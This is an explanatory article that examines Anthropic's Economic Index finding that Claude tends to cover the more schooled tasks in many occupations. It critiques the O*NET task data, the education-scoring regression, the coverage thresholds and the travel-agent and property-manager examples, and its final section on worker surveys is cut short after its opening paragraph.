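# Whether Claude takes the hardest or the most routine work in different occupations

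## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what Anthropic set out to measure

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports in which the AI company Anthropic describes what people and businesses do with its model, Claude. For the fourth report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) worked out what would remain of each occupation if it lost the tasks that people already bring to Claude. The remaining work would more often be simpler, as it would for travel agents, who would lose trip planning and keep ticketing and payments. Property managers' work would instead get more demanding, because they would lose the bookkeeping and keep the negotiating.

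Both results are calculated from job descriptions and usage records, not from observing changes at travel agencies. In the shorter summary that Anthropic (2026) released on the same day, its researchers write that they are not necessarily predicting such changes, because the labour market could adjust in ways the calculation leaves out. How reliable the contrast is depends on the data used, starting with the list of tasks in each job.

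### Tasks and the O*NET database

Economists who study automation mostly break jobs down into tasks, such as debugging code or cutting hair, because a machine can take over part of an occupation and leave the rest. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, for instance, but they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation. Statistics on how many people hold each job don't show this kind of change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, followed the task content of American work from 1960 to 1998. They estimated that computers' effect on tasks could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers after 1970, and that almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same.

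Anthropic took its list of tasks from O*NET, a free public occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET contains data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. Its *Travel Agents* entry lists eight tasks: asking customers where and how they want to travel, planning and selling tours, working out costs, booking transport and hotels, printing or requesting tickets, collecting payment, keeping records, and handing out brochures. The entry *Property, Real Estate, and Community Association Managers* covers both property managers and real estate managers, and Anthropic uses both names for them. Their tasks in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* include keeping records of rentals and running costs, and negotiating sales and leases. O*NET also lists meeting with boards of directors to resolve disputes between neighbours.

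The sociologist Michael Handel was impressed by the O*NET database's scope and large worker surveys but found gaps, duplication and vague wording. Its staff also revise it piecemeal, and *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records one release that refreshed the task ratings of just 78 occupations. Parts of the travel agents' entry already look old, such as the mention of using carrier tariff books to work out fares. When Anthropic deletes Claude's tasks from such a list, the tasks that remain may differ from what a working travel agent would have left to do.

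### How Anthropic matches conversations to tasks

Anthropic's researchers do this without reading the conversations, using a system called *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar conversations and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations. Claude writes a description of each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that could still identify someone. To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial transcripts whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

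Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) adapted Clio to O*NET's fixed list of tasks for the first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* The list was too long for a single prompt, so they had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and 19,530 individual tasks at the bottom. Claude first judges whether a conversation relates to an occupation's work. If it does, Claude picks the best heading at each level until it reaches one task. When people checked 150 of these matches, they found 95.3% acceptable at the top level and 86% at the level of the individual task. The 150 matches came from conversations on which users had sent feedback, which may not be typical.

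A larger difficulty is that a match identifies the kind of work but not who is doing it. Handa and colleagues give the example of someone planning a personal trip, which counts towards the tasks of a travel agent. This may be tolerable noise for most occupations, but it makes the evidence on travel agents hard to interpret, because heavy use of Claude for itineraries could come from agents who delegate their planning or from holidaymakers who have stopped going to an agent. Delegation would change the agent's job, while lost customers would mean fewer agents, whatever tasks the remaining ones perform.

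### The January 2026 sample

Anthropic drew two samples from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025, when most users were on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One contains a million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai, the chat app. The other contains a million records from the API, which software uses to send requests to Claude, mostly on behalf of businesses. Each API record is a single request and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude classified 74% of the API records as work. It classified 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal.

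Anthropic also sorts each record by how the person and the model divide the work. *Automation* means handing Claude a task to complete, either with one instruction ("directive" use) or by feeding back results, such as error messages, until the task is done. *Augmentation* means working on the task with Claude, by refining a draft together, asking it to explain something, or having it check finished work. In November 2025, augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations and automation 45%. Three months earlier, automation had been slightly more common. About three-quarters of API records were automation.

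These labels describe only what happens inside the conversation. A user who delegates a whole report in one instruction may then spend hours rewriting it elsewhere. Handa and colleagues point out that the true share of augmentation could therefore be higher than measured.

### Task coverage

The rest of the analysis depends on *task coverage*, the share of an occupation's listed tasks that appear in Claude usage data, which is calculated from the matched conversations. In the first paper, a task counted if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. All of an occupation's tasks are weighted equally. Travel agents have eight listed tasks, so two that appear in the data give them 25% coverage.

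Handa and colleagues studied a week of Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 and found that the conversations covered at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. They covered at least half of the tasks in about 11% of occupations, and at least three-quarters in only about 4%. For physical therapists, they covered a quarter of the tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. For foreign language teachers, they covered 75%, but not writing grant proposals. By January 2026, Anthropic listed grant writing among the tasks Claude covers in several teaching professions.

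Over the same period, the 36% rose to 49%. The later figure pools data from all the reports to date, so the increase is less of a trend than it looks. A pooled count cannot fall, because a task stays in once it has appeared, and every extra million conversations gives rare tasks another chance to reach 15 conversations. Some of the increase must reflect wider use, as the grant writing suggests, but the two percentages alone cannot show how much. Both are also shares of occupations, with small occupations counting as much as large ones.

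Coverage also ignores how well Claude did a task, whether the user delegated it or only asked for an explanation, and how many hours a week a worker spends on it. In the January report, Anthropic addressed some of this with a second measure, *effective AI coverage*, which estimates the share of a worker's day that Claude could do successfully. For the question about skill, Anthropic returned to the list of covered tasks on Claude.ai, scored every task by the schooling it seems to require, and checked whether the covered tasks rank high or low within each job.

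### The older expectation: computers take routine work

For two decades, the standard answer would have been that computers take the most routine work, or close to it. Autor and colleagues argued in 2003 that computers replace people in *routine* tasks, which they defined as tasks a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, such as record-keeping and calculation. Many other tasks are not routine in this sense because the people who perform them cannot state the rules they follow. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this: "We can know more than we can tell." Their table of examples lists legal writing, medical diagnosis, and persuading and managing others as nonroutine tasks, where they expected computers to make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

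Their model fits in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Output Q depends on routine labour L_R, computers C and nonroutine labour L_N. Computers and routine labour are added together, so one can replace the other unit for unit. As computers get cheaper, employers will pay less for routine work. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so each hour of it becomes more valuable as C grows. Workers who can move towards nonroutine tasks do so, and demand rises for educated workers, who have the advantage in those tasks.

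If Claude behaved like the computers in this model, we would expect most jobs to look like the property manager's, in which Claude takes over the record-keeping and the person still handles the negotiations.

The prediction depended on computers needing explicit instructions, and Autor and colleagues tied it to the technology of their time. They mention neural networks in a footnote, as software under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Language models are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text, so they can draft a legal document without anyone first writing down the rules for doing it. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers hold jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, with the greatest exposure in well-paid occupations that require degrees. Gupta and Kumar (2026),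 in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, credit that finding with overturning the routine-task view.

Exposure estimates describe what a model could do. Records of what people do with Claude show a similar pattern, but only up to a certain level of training. Handa and colleagues found that occupations that typically need a bachelor's degree had 50% more use than expected from their baseline share. Occupations that need even longer training, including pharmacists and lawyers, had only 58% of the expected use. They suggest that physical work, regulation and access to sensitive information may limit use in these occupations.

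"Routine" and "low-skilled" mean different things, however. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were nonroutine tasks in 2003, yet most adults could do both. A routine task can also count as skilled. Working out the cost of a trip is calculation, a standard example of routine work, but Anthropic lists it among the more skilled tasks that travel agents would lose because it measures skill by schooling. The January result therefore bears on whether Claude takes the parts of a job that require more education, but it is only indirect evidence on whether Claude takes the nonroutine parts.

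Gupta and Kumar make a different objection, to the task view itself. Subtracting tasks from a job assumes that the job continues with the tasks that are left. An AI agent, in their sense, receives a goal, chooses its own tools and delivers finished work without human intervention. They imagine a bookkeeping system that closes the monthly accounts at 80% of a human's quality, with one reviewer catching the errors of fifty such systems. They argue that an employer would then abolish the bookkeeper's post rather than redesign it around the remaining fifth of the tasks. The figures are hypothetical, and the argument is strongest for work that is entirely digital. Still, it shows a limit of the January exercise, which can describe a job that changes but not one that disappears.

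### Two meanings of "deskilling"

Anthropic uses the word *deskilling* for what would happen to travel agents, but people use it for two different things. Deskilling of a job is a fall in the average skill that its remaining tasks require. The calculation shows the opposite, upskilling, for property managers. The word can also mean skill loss in workers, when an ability weakens or never forms because a tool does the work.

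Either can happen without the other. An experienced travel agent who now only issues tickets has a deskilled job but still knows, for a while at least, how to plan a month in Japan. A technical writer might keep every task in the job, let Claude write the first draft of each one, and gradually get worse at drafting. The property manager's job could even be upskilled while the people doing it lose skill, if new managers used to learn how a building's finances work by keeping its books.

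The January report measured only the deskilling and upskilling of jobs. It used conversations from a single week and the wording of O*NET's task statements, neither of which could show whether anyone who used Claude was getting better or worse at their work.

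## How the report scored each task's skill and removed the tasks Claude covers

To find out whether Claude takes the more skilled part of a job, Anthropic needed a skill score for every task in it. O*NET rates how important, relevant and frequent each task is, but doesn't give a level of education for individual tasks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has education figures, but only for whole occupations. Anthropic therefore trained a statistical model to predict an occupation's years of schooling from the wording of one of its tasks, and used that prediction, called *predicted task education*, as the task's score.

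### From a task's wording to years of schooling

Anthropic first converted each task statement into a list of 768 numbers, called an *embedding*, using a freely available language model, all-mpnet-base-v2. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so "collect payment from customers" should end up close to "take money at the counter" even though they share hardly any words. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the documentation for the software library that distributes the model, describes it as a general-purpose tool trained on more than a billion pairs of texts, so it was not built to measure skill.

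Social scientists often use embeddings to compare short texts. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used a smaller model from the same family to match instructions written for AI agents with O*NET tasks. That required only finding which texts were alike, but Anthropic went further and used the embedding to predict a quantity.

The second step is a regression, a formula that weights each of the 768 numbers and adds them up:

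predicted years = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇₆₈x₇₆₈

The x's are the task's embedding. The b's are weights, the same for every task, and a computer chooses them so that the predictions come close to the schooling figures of the occupations the tasks belong to. With so many weights, an ordinary regression can pick up accidents of wording. *Ridge regression* limits this by minimising the prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights:

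Σ(actual years − predicted years)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₇₆₈²)

A larger λ means a heavier penalty, which makes the formula steadier but also pulls the predictions towards the overall average. A one-year difference between two scores should therefore not be read too literally.

Anthropic gives the example of the legal secretary, which it counts as a 12-year occupation, meaning a high-school education. The model's target is therefore 12 years for every task on the legal secretary's list. One of those tasks is searching legal publications and databases for laws and rulings relevant to pending cases. The model predicts 17.7 years for this task because its wording resembles the tasks of lawyers and paralegals.

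An occupation's single figure for years of schooling hides differences between its tasks, and Anthropic uses predictions based on each task's wording to bring them out. A gap between the prediction and the occupation's figure is therefore useful here, though in most uses of regression it would just be an error. The 5.7-year gap for this search could still be an error, and the method can't distinguish the two. Legal secretaries do the search in a job that Anthropic counts as needing 12 years of school, which is some evidence that the search does not take 17.7. Perhaps they are doing part of a lawyer's work, or perhaps the embedding does not separate finding the relevant cases from knowing what to do with them.

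The differences within a job also depend on how closely the formula fits. If it reproduced every occupation's figure exactly, all of a legal secretary's tasks would score 12, and removing any of them would change nothing. With an enormous λ, every task in the economy would get the same score, and removal would again change nothing. The tasks of one job get different scores only somewhere between these extremes. The report's description of the method gives neither the value of λ nor a measure of how accurate the predictions are. A good fit across occupations would show that the formula can distinguish lawyers from cleaners, but not that it can rank the tasks of one secretary. Testing that would require people who know the job to rate its tasks one by one.

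It is also not entirely clear which measure of education the model was meant to predict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both the level typically needed to enter an occupation and the level its current workers have completed, and Anthropic does not specify which it used. The 12 years for legal secretaries look like an entry requirement, since Data USA's *Legal secretaries and administrative assistants* counts 18,591 with some college, 15,063 with a high-school education and 13,545 with a bachelor's degree, and their average would be well above 12. Completed schooling would be a better guide to who does the work, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that some detailed occupations share the same figures because the Census Bureau combines them.

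Researchers can estimate education levels for individual skills, rather than whole occupations, without analyzing text. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2023) scores each skill by the average schooling of the occupations that use it, giving more weight to those that need it at a high level. This works because the same skills recur across O*NET's occupations. Most task statements belong to just one occupation, so Anthropic could not average in the same way and had to rely on resemblance between texts instead.

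### A second education measure in the same report

Anthropic's report also measures *prompt education*, which is easy to confuse with predicted task education because both are given in years of schooling. Prompt education is Claude's estimate of how many years of schooling a person would need to understand what the user wrote. It averages 13.8 years for software development requests and a little over 9 for help with everyday personal matters. The report uses prompt education for its finding that Claude speeds up college-level work more than high-school-level work, and predicted task education for its finding that Claude covers the tasks that require more education.

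Prompt education could not have replaced the other measure, because it exists only for tasks with prompts, and the removal exercise also requires scores for tasks that nobody brings to Claude. The two measures can also differ for the same task, since a user can use simple words to ask a question that takes legal training to answer.

To check prompt education, Anthropic had a researcher compare Claude's ratings with human judgement on a small set of transcripts. It also found that, across occupations, the measure rises with the share of workers who hold a bachelor's degree. Anthropic is confident that the measure is directionally right but warns that it may be somewhat low for many tasks. AI models' ratings tend to be more reliable for ranking than for absolute levels. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge how far AI could help with the same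 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The models ranked them similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs that scored above the halfway mark ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The study rated exposure to AI rather than schooling, but its results are a reason to be careful with any absolute number from a single model.

Predicted task education avoids this problem because a fixed formula produces the score. Claude still uses its judgement to decide which task a conversation belongs to.

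### The arithmetic of removal

The average predicted education is 14.4 years for tasks that appear in Claude.ai data, compared with 13.2 years for all O*NET tasks. The higher figure is about the level of an American associate's degree, which normally takes two years of college. Anthropic weighted the distribution of all tasks by employment, so tasks in occupations with more workers count for more.

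The task-removal exercise then deletes the covered tasks from each job and takes the average of the rest. What happens to that average follows from a short piece of algebra. Let M be the average score of all the tasks in a job, C the average of the covered ones, and s the share of tasks that are covered. The average of what remains, R, is

R = (M − sC) / (1 − s)

and subtracting M gives the change:

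R − M = s/(1 − s) × (M − C)

The fraction s/(1 − s) is positive whenever Claude covers some but not all of the tasks, so the direction of the change depends only on whether C is above or below M. On this measure, a job loses skill when its covered tasks score higher than the job's average, and gains skill when they score lower. The average for the whole economy doesn't affect the direction. For example, losing a 14-year task would deskill a job that averages 12 years and upskill one that averages 16.

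The share s affects only the size of the change. If Claude covers a quarter of the tasks, the job's average moves by a third of the difference between M and C. If it covers half, the average moves by the whole difference, and if it covers nine-tenths, by nine times the difference. The result for a heavily covered job therefore depends on the scores of the few remaining tasks, and one badly scored task can determine it. If Claude covers every task, the formula is undefined because there are no remaining tasks to average.

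Four technical writing tasks quoted by Anthropic illustrate the calculation. Claude covers two of them, analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7 years) and reviewing published material to recommend changes (16.4). The other two are drawing sketches (13.6) and observing production and experiments (13.5). The four tasks average 15.55 years, and the two covered tasks average 17.55. Half the tasks are covered, so the fraction equals 1 and the average changes by 15.55 − 17.55, falling two years to 13.55. This is not the result for the whole occupation, which has more tasks, and Anthropic presumably picked these four to make the contrast clear.

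The example assumes that each task counts equally and that a covered task disappears completely, and its result depends heavily on both assumptions. If Claude instead saved half of the time that the two covered tasks take, the same formula would apply, with the share of work removed (a quarter) in place of s. If the covered tasks did disappear but had taken up only a tenth of the writer's week, only a tenth of the work would be removed.

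| Assumption about the four tasks | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time on each; covered tasks disappear | 15.55 | 13.55 | −2.00 |
| Equal time on each; covered tasks take half as long | 15.55 | 14.88 | −0.67 |
| Covered tasks fill a tenth of the week and disappear | 13.95 | 13.55 | −0.40 |

The direction is the same in all three rows because both covered tasks score above both of the others. In most jobs, the scores of covered and uncovered tasks probably overlap. For example, Claude might cover one task that scores 16 years and one that scores 12, in a job where every other task scores 13. Counted equally, the covered tasks average 14, and removing them deskills the job. If they are weighted by hours and the 12-year task takes nine-tenths of the covered hours, they average 12.4, and removing them upskills the job. Anthropic used estimates of how long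 tasks take for effective AI coverage in the same chapter, but does not report whether applying them here changes the skill result.

### Why the economy-wide gap is weaker evidence than it looks

The tasks Claude covers have an average score of 14.4, compared with 13.2 for all tasks, but such a gap can exist without Claude deskilling any job. For example, an economy might have two occupations with ten tasks each, programmers whose tasks all score 16 and cleaners whose tasks all score 11. If Claude covers five of the programmers' tasks and none of the cleaners', the average is 16 for covered tasks and 13.5 for all tasks, a gap about twice as wide as the real one. Removing the covered tasks lowers the average across the economy to about 12.7, but the average within each occupation stays the same because the programmers' remaining tasks still score 16 and the cleaners' still score 11.

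Some of the real gap must come from differences between occupations, because people in office jobs use Claude more. Anthropic notes that the gap fits its earlier findings about white-collar use. The two averages cannot show how much of the 1.2 years comes from differences between occupations and how much from differences within them.

Even if the gap is accurate, it does not imply a large drop in the average skill of the remaining tasks. Claude.ai conversations matched a little over 3,000 of O*NET's roughly 19,500 tasks, or about 15%. If the share were the same after weighting by employment, removing those tasks would lower the economy's average by only about 0.2 years, or by 0.6 years if the share were one-third.

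The claim about jobs therefore depends on the calculation within each occupation. Anthropic reports that this calculation shows deskilling in most occupations. The chapter gives task scores from a few of them as examples, but not the number of occupations that gain or lose skill, or the average size of the change. A job that loses a twentieth of a year and a job that loses two years both count as deskilled. Without the sizes, we can't tell how many results are so close to zero that a slightly different model could reverse them.

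### Schooling is a poor stand-in for difficulty

Anthropic itself raises an objection to the score, which is based on formal education and so barely reflects apprenticeship or years of practice. An electrician's task of connecting wires to circuit breakers and transformers scores low because people in jobs with tasks like that tend to have spent fewer years in school, yet few people without training could do it safely. Anthropic expects that the same task would rank high under the measure of expertise proposed by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work inspired the exercise.

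This probably tilts the result towards deskilling. Tasks that involve analysing, researching and writing score high because they resemble the work of people with degrees, and they are also the tasks a chat program can most easily help with. Tasks done by hand or in person score lower, and a chat program can't do them. For technical writers, Claude covers analysing and reviewing but not sketching and observing. The tasks it covers could be described as the most skilled ones or, just as accurately, as the ones a person does with text at a desk. Watching an experiment closely enough to explain it in a manual may be no easier than the tasks Claude covers.

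A single score per task also doesn't show how hard a particular piece of work was. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the report that a "debugging" task could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. Both get the same predicted task education. Reviewing published material, at 16.4 years, could likewise mean catching inconsistent headings or rethinking a whole manual. If people mostly give Claude the easy versions, it is doing the routine part of a task that the exercise removes as skilled work. Prompt education might partly show this, since simple prompts on a high-scoring task would suggest that users are bringing simpler versions of it, although a simple prompt can also pose a hard problem.

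The score still has some use. Years of schooling distinguish many kinds of work, and the method can give a secretary's tasks different scores, which a single figure for the occupation cannot. But a higher score can show at most that a task requires more education, and even that is inferred from the task's wording.

### When a task counts as covered

The calculation also uses a list of tasks to delete, and a task can qualify with only 15 conversations in a sample of a million. The most common task, correcting errors in software, accounts for about 6% of conversations, or some 60,000. The calculation deletes both tasks completely, even though one has 4,000 times as many conversations as the other.

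At such low numbers, Claude's errors in matching conversations to tasks can make a task count as covered when nobody used Claude for it. If Claude matched one in a thousand of those 60,000 software conversations to the same wrong task, that task would have 60 conversations, enough to count as covered.

Anthropic was stricter in other parts of the same report. When it compared measures such as prompt education across tasks, it required at least 100 conversations per task to reduce measurement error. It required 200 when estimating productivity growth, which gave an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised that estimate to about 5 points. Rare tasks can therefore change a result, but the report does not similarly test how a higher threshold would affect the skill finding.

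A low threshold can be defended on the grounds that fifteen conversations in one week's sample represent many more over a year, and that many people may later hand over a task that a few have begun to hand over. But then the exercise is about where use of Claude might spread, and it leaves out tasks that Claude could do but few people have tried. Anthropic's *labor market impacts*, a separate paper on which jobs are exposed to AI, mentions legal constraints as one reason why use can lag behind what is theoretically possible. A task may be uncovered because Claude can't do it, or because regulation or an employer's habits have so far kept people from using Claude for it.

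The list of covered tasks also draws on all kinds of conversation, including coursework and personal use. A student's literature review resembles the work of researchers and analysts, so coursework may push high-scoring tasks over the threshold in occupations where few workers use Claude. That would raise the average skill score of the covered tasks without reflecting use at work.

### What happens to the work after Claude has helped

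Deleting a covered task assumes that the worker no longer does it. Anthropic presents this as a hypothetical rather than an observation, describing what work would remain if tasks done with AI shrank as a share of the job. But in augmentation, the more common pattern on Claude.ai, the person keeps working on the task. Anthropic gives the example of a conversation that matches a teacher's task of lecturing. It is unclear how that conversation would reduce the teacher's hours in front of a class.

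The exercise assessed only tasks done on Claude.ai and left out API traffic, which may be a better place to find tasks that people have stopped doing themselves, since most of it is automation. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and suggests using API data in future to see which tasks businesses have built into their operations. It is hard to guess how including that data would change the result. Office and administrative work makes up 15% of API records, compared with 8% of Claude.ai conversations, so the API data might add more low-scoring tasks. But software work is also more common in the API data, and API use covers a narrower range of tasks overall.

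The calculation also leaves out new tasks that a job might gain. A technical writer who stops drafting may spend the time checking Claude's drafts, but O*NET's list has no such task to include in the average. Anthropic raises a related objection to its own result, which is that Claude is least reliable on the most complex work, so experts might become more valuable for judging what it produces. In that case, the skilled work would stay in the job in a different form.

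Anthropic presents the result only as a first-order effect and a useful signal of the most immediate changes AI might bring to occupations. It expects the list of covered tasks to change as models improve and users find new applications, which could reverse the direction of the skill change for some jobs.

Other researchers can test part of this, with some effort. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), the guide to the public dataset, lists usage counts and prompt education for individual tasks, but not predicted task education or the results of the removal exercise. It describes prompt education as the schooling "required for the task", so readers could mistake it for predicted task education. The embedding model, O*NET's task statements and the government's education figures are all public, so researchers could build a similar score and try different values of λ, a threshold of 100 conversations,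 or weights for working time. Without Anthropic's own scores, though, they would find it hard to tell whether a different answer came from those choices or from an imperfect copy of the original score.

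## Which occupations would lose their most skilled tasks and which their least skilled

Anthropic illustrates its result with a few occupations. The table shows the tasks it quotes for each, with the predicted education level in years where it gives one. The first three rows are examples of deskilling, and the last is an example of upskilling.

| Occupation | Tasks Claude covers | Tasks that remain |
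|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field (18.7); reviewing published material (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5); working out costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) |
| Several teaching professions | Grading; advising students; writing grants; doing research | Lecturing in person; managing a classroom |
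| Real estate managers | Maintaining sales records (12.8); comparing rents with market rates (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architecture firms; meeting with boards |

### Technical writers and travel agents

Technical writers are the clearer case. The lower-scoring of their covered tasks is still 2.8 years above the higher-scoring of their remaining tasks, so a somewhat different model would probably also rank the covered tasks higher. Writers would keep the work done away from the text, such as watching a production line or an experiment and sketching what they see. But they watch an experiment so that they can explain it, and a company that gave all the analysing and revising to Claude would have little reason to employ someone just to watch.

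The travel agents' four quoted tasks differ much less, all scoring within two years of each other. With equal weight and no other tasks counted, their average falls by 0.85 years after the removal, from 12.6 to 11.75, compared with a fall of two years for the technical writers' four tasks. Working out the cost of a trip scores only a tenth of a year below planning and selling a tour. Planning a good trip takes knowledge of places and of the customer, while adding up fares takes only arithmetic, so such close scores probably miss much of what people pay a travel agent for.

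Anthropic doesn't say what happens to the other four tasks on the travel agents' O*NET list, which include talking with customers about the trip they want. If agents keep that task, their job would still involve much more than handling tickets and payments.

Travel agents would also probably not keep the ticketing and payment work, since airlines and booking sites have handled both online for years. These tasks presumably count as uncovered because hardly anyone asks Claude to print a ticket. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to travel agents' future work, even if it is right that people use Claude for planning.

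### Property managers

The real estate managers' covered tasks score less than a year below the travel agents'. Keeping sales records, at 12.8 years, would be slightly above the average of the four quoted tasks in the travel agent's job. Claude covers tasks that require fairly similar schooling in both jobs, so most of the contrast must come from the tasks it doesn't cover. Anthropic gives no scores for the loans, the negotiations or the board meetings, so the rise in the real estate managers' average could be large or tiny.

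The direction of the change is plausible because negotiating with an architecture firm resembles the work of senior managers, who tend to have more schooling than people who keep records. Lenders and boards also want to deal with a person who can be held responsible for the building.

A manager can still use Claude to prepare for those meetings, though the records may not show it. A request to compare two loan offers, for example, could match a financial analyst's task. In June 2026 Anthropic published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for tasks other than management itself. Some of those sessions may also help with managing but look like analysis or writing. If so, Claude would be helping with the property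 manager's negotiations more than the records suggest, and the upskilling would partly result from how Claude sorts conversations.

### What decides the side

In all these jobs, Claude covers desk work with text or figures. A job would therefore lose its most skilled tasks if its desk work scores higher than the rest of the job, and its least skilled tasks if it scores lower. The rest of the job may be physical, clerical, face to face or legally reserved for licence holders, and each of these affects the comparison differently.

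Physical work usually pushes a job towards deskilling, sometimes in a way that few people would recognise as deskilling. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of occupational exposure to AI, a language model estimated that AI could more than halve the time pest control workers need to document their hours and activities. If Claude took over that paperwork, the workers would keep the inspecting, trapping and spraying. Those tasks probably score lower than paperwork, because people in manual jobs have on average spent fewer years in school. The exercise would then count pest control as deskilled, even though the workers would have lost only paperwork.

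Physical work can also score high on years of schooling. According to Anthropic, Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not their hands-on research with specialised laboratory equipment. Similarly, Anthropic lists representing clients in court among the tasks AI still can't do. Searching for relevant court decisions scored 17.7 years of schooling even on a legal secretary's task list. A lawyer would thus have highly schooled work among both the tasks lost and the tasks kept, and a small difference between the two averages would determine whether the occupation counts as losing its more skilled or less skilled tasks.

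Rules may sometimes keep Claude from doing a task it could help with. Researchers who rated what language models could do judged that a model could speed up authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this. If the rules changed, Claude could start doing such a task without any improvement in the model, and that might change whether the job would lose its most skilled or its least skilled tasks.

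This also suggests why upskilling is less common. It requires a job that combines fairly simple desk work with more demanding work away from the desk. Property managers fit because many keep their own records. In larger organisations, clerks do much of the record-keeping, and O*NET lists clerks as separate occupations. A senior professional's task list may therefore contain little clerical work for Claude to remove. Anthropic does not offer this explanation, and testing it would require the scores for every job.

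### How many occupations are on each side

Anthropic reports deskilling in most occupations and the opposite in what its summary calls "a rarer few", without giving a count of either group.

It is also unclear whether "most occupations" means most of O*NET's list or most of the jobs where Claude covers at least one task. Many jobs have no covered tasks, so they are neither deskilled nor upskilled. In its later paper on the labour market, Anthropic found that 30% of American workers were in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The January exercise used a looser test, which would leave fewer jobs without coverage.

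The existing coverage figures limit how large many of the changes can be. About half of occupations have less than a quarter of their tasks covered. By the removal formula, average schooling in those jobs would move by less than a third of the difference between the covered tasks and the whole job. For the four travel agent tasks, that difference is 0.85 years. A job with the same difference and less than a quarter of its tasks covered would lose under 0.3 years of schooling on average.

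A count of occupations could also mislead because O*NET divides some kinds of work much more finely than others. It lists university teachers by subject, such as history, chemistry and nursing, in more than thirty separate occupations. If Claude covers research and grant writing in most of these, one kind of job would add about thirty occupations to the deskilled count. A count of workers would be more useful and might give a different majority.

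### Who is using Claude for these tasks

A task may count as covered because people outside the occupation use Claude for it, and Anthropic acknowledges in the June report that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs.

In the same report, 49% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for a plan or strategy were personal and 44% were for work. Travel itineraries were among the most common personal plans, while work plans mostly concerned starting a business or producing content. Anthropic does not connect these findings with its result for travel agents, but much of the trip planning in the data probably comes from people arranging their own holidays.

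If so, the records show customers bypassing the travel agent, which could make the job either more or less skilled. Travellers with simple plans might stop using agents, leaving fewer agents to handle more complicated trips, such as a tour for forty people or a honeymoon across four countries. The average skill in the job would then rise. Or travellers might bring an itinerary from Claude and want an agent only to book it, which would make the job simpler, as Anthropic's calculation suggests. Task coverage would be the same in both cases.

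Other jobs that serve the public have the same problem. Anthropic notes that Claude.ai has more conversations than the API in healthcare and in community and social services, where users seek advice, counselling or information on personal matters. These users seem much more likely to be patients and clients than nurses and social workers. Similarly, a tenant who asks Claude whether a rent increase is reasonable could add to the measured coverage of a property manager's task of comparing rents with market rates. The manager would still have to make the comparison, and might have to defend it to a better-informed tenant. The upskilling result is therefore open to the same doubt as the deskilling result.

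Chats about technical writers' tasks are less likely to come from the general public, but many workers in other occupations do similar tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with a survey of American workers, and found that systems for classifying chats tend to assign them to tasks with broad, generic names. More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages in the data were classified as editing written materials or documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as preparing a legal document or a research report, and a classifier that doesn't know the user's occupation can easily miss this. Reviewing published material and recommending changes, the technical writers' task that scored 16.4 years, is similarly broad, and some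 of the conversations assigned to it may well come from engineers or students improving their own reports.

Even when people are clearly using AI for work, the task often belongs to a different occupation from their own. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) studied more than 800,000 work-related messages from ChatGPT business customers who had told OpenAI their occupation when they signed up. These customers worked in eight fields, including engineering, finance and marketing. Chin and Richmond classed 61.5% of the messages as generic work, such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation, as when a salesperson analyses customer data that once went to an analyst.

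None of the eight fields corresponds to travel agents, teachers, technical writers or property managers, so the percentage may not apply to them. But it does show how a task can appear in usage data without leaving the job that O*NET assigns it to. Among moderate ChatGPT users, these cross-occupation messages made up 18.9% of work messages in workspaces with two to five accounts and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may have no specialist to ask. A small firm whose engineer writes the manual with an AI model may never have employed a technical writer.

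### What workers say they use AI for

Asking workers avoids this confusion. Bick and colleagues identified each person's occupation, then showed them its ten most important activities. People marked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used generative AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers took part in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

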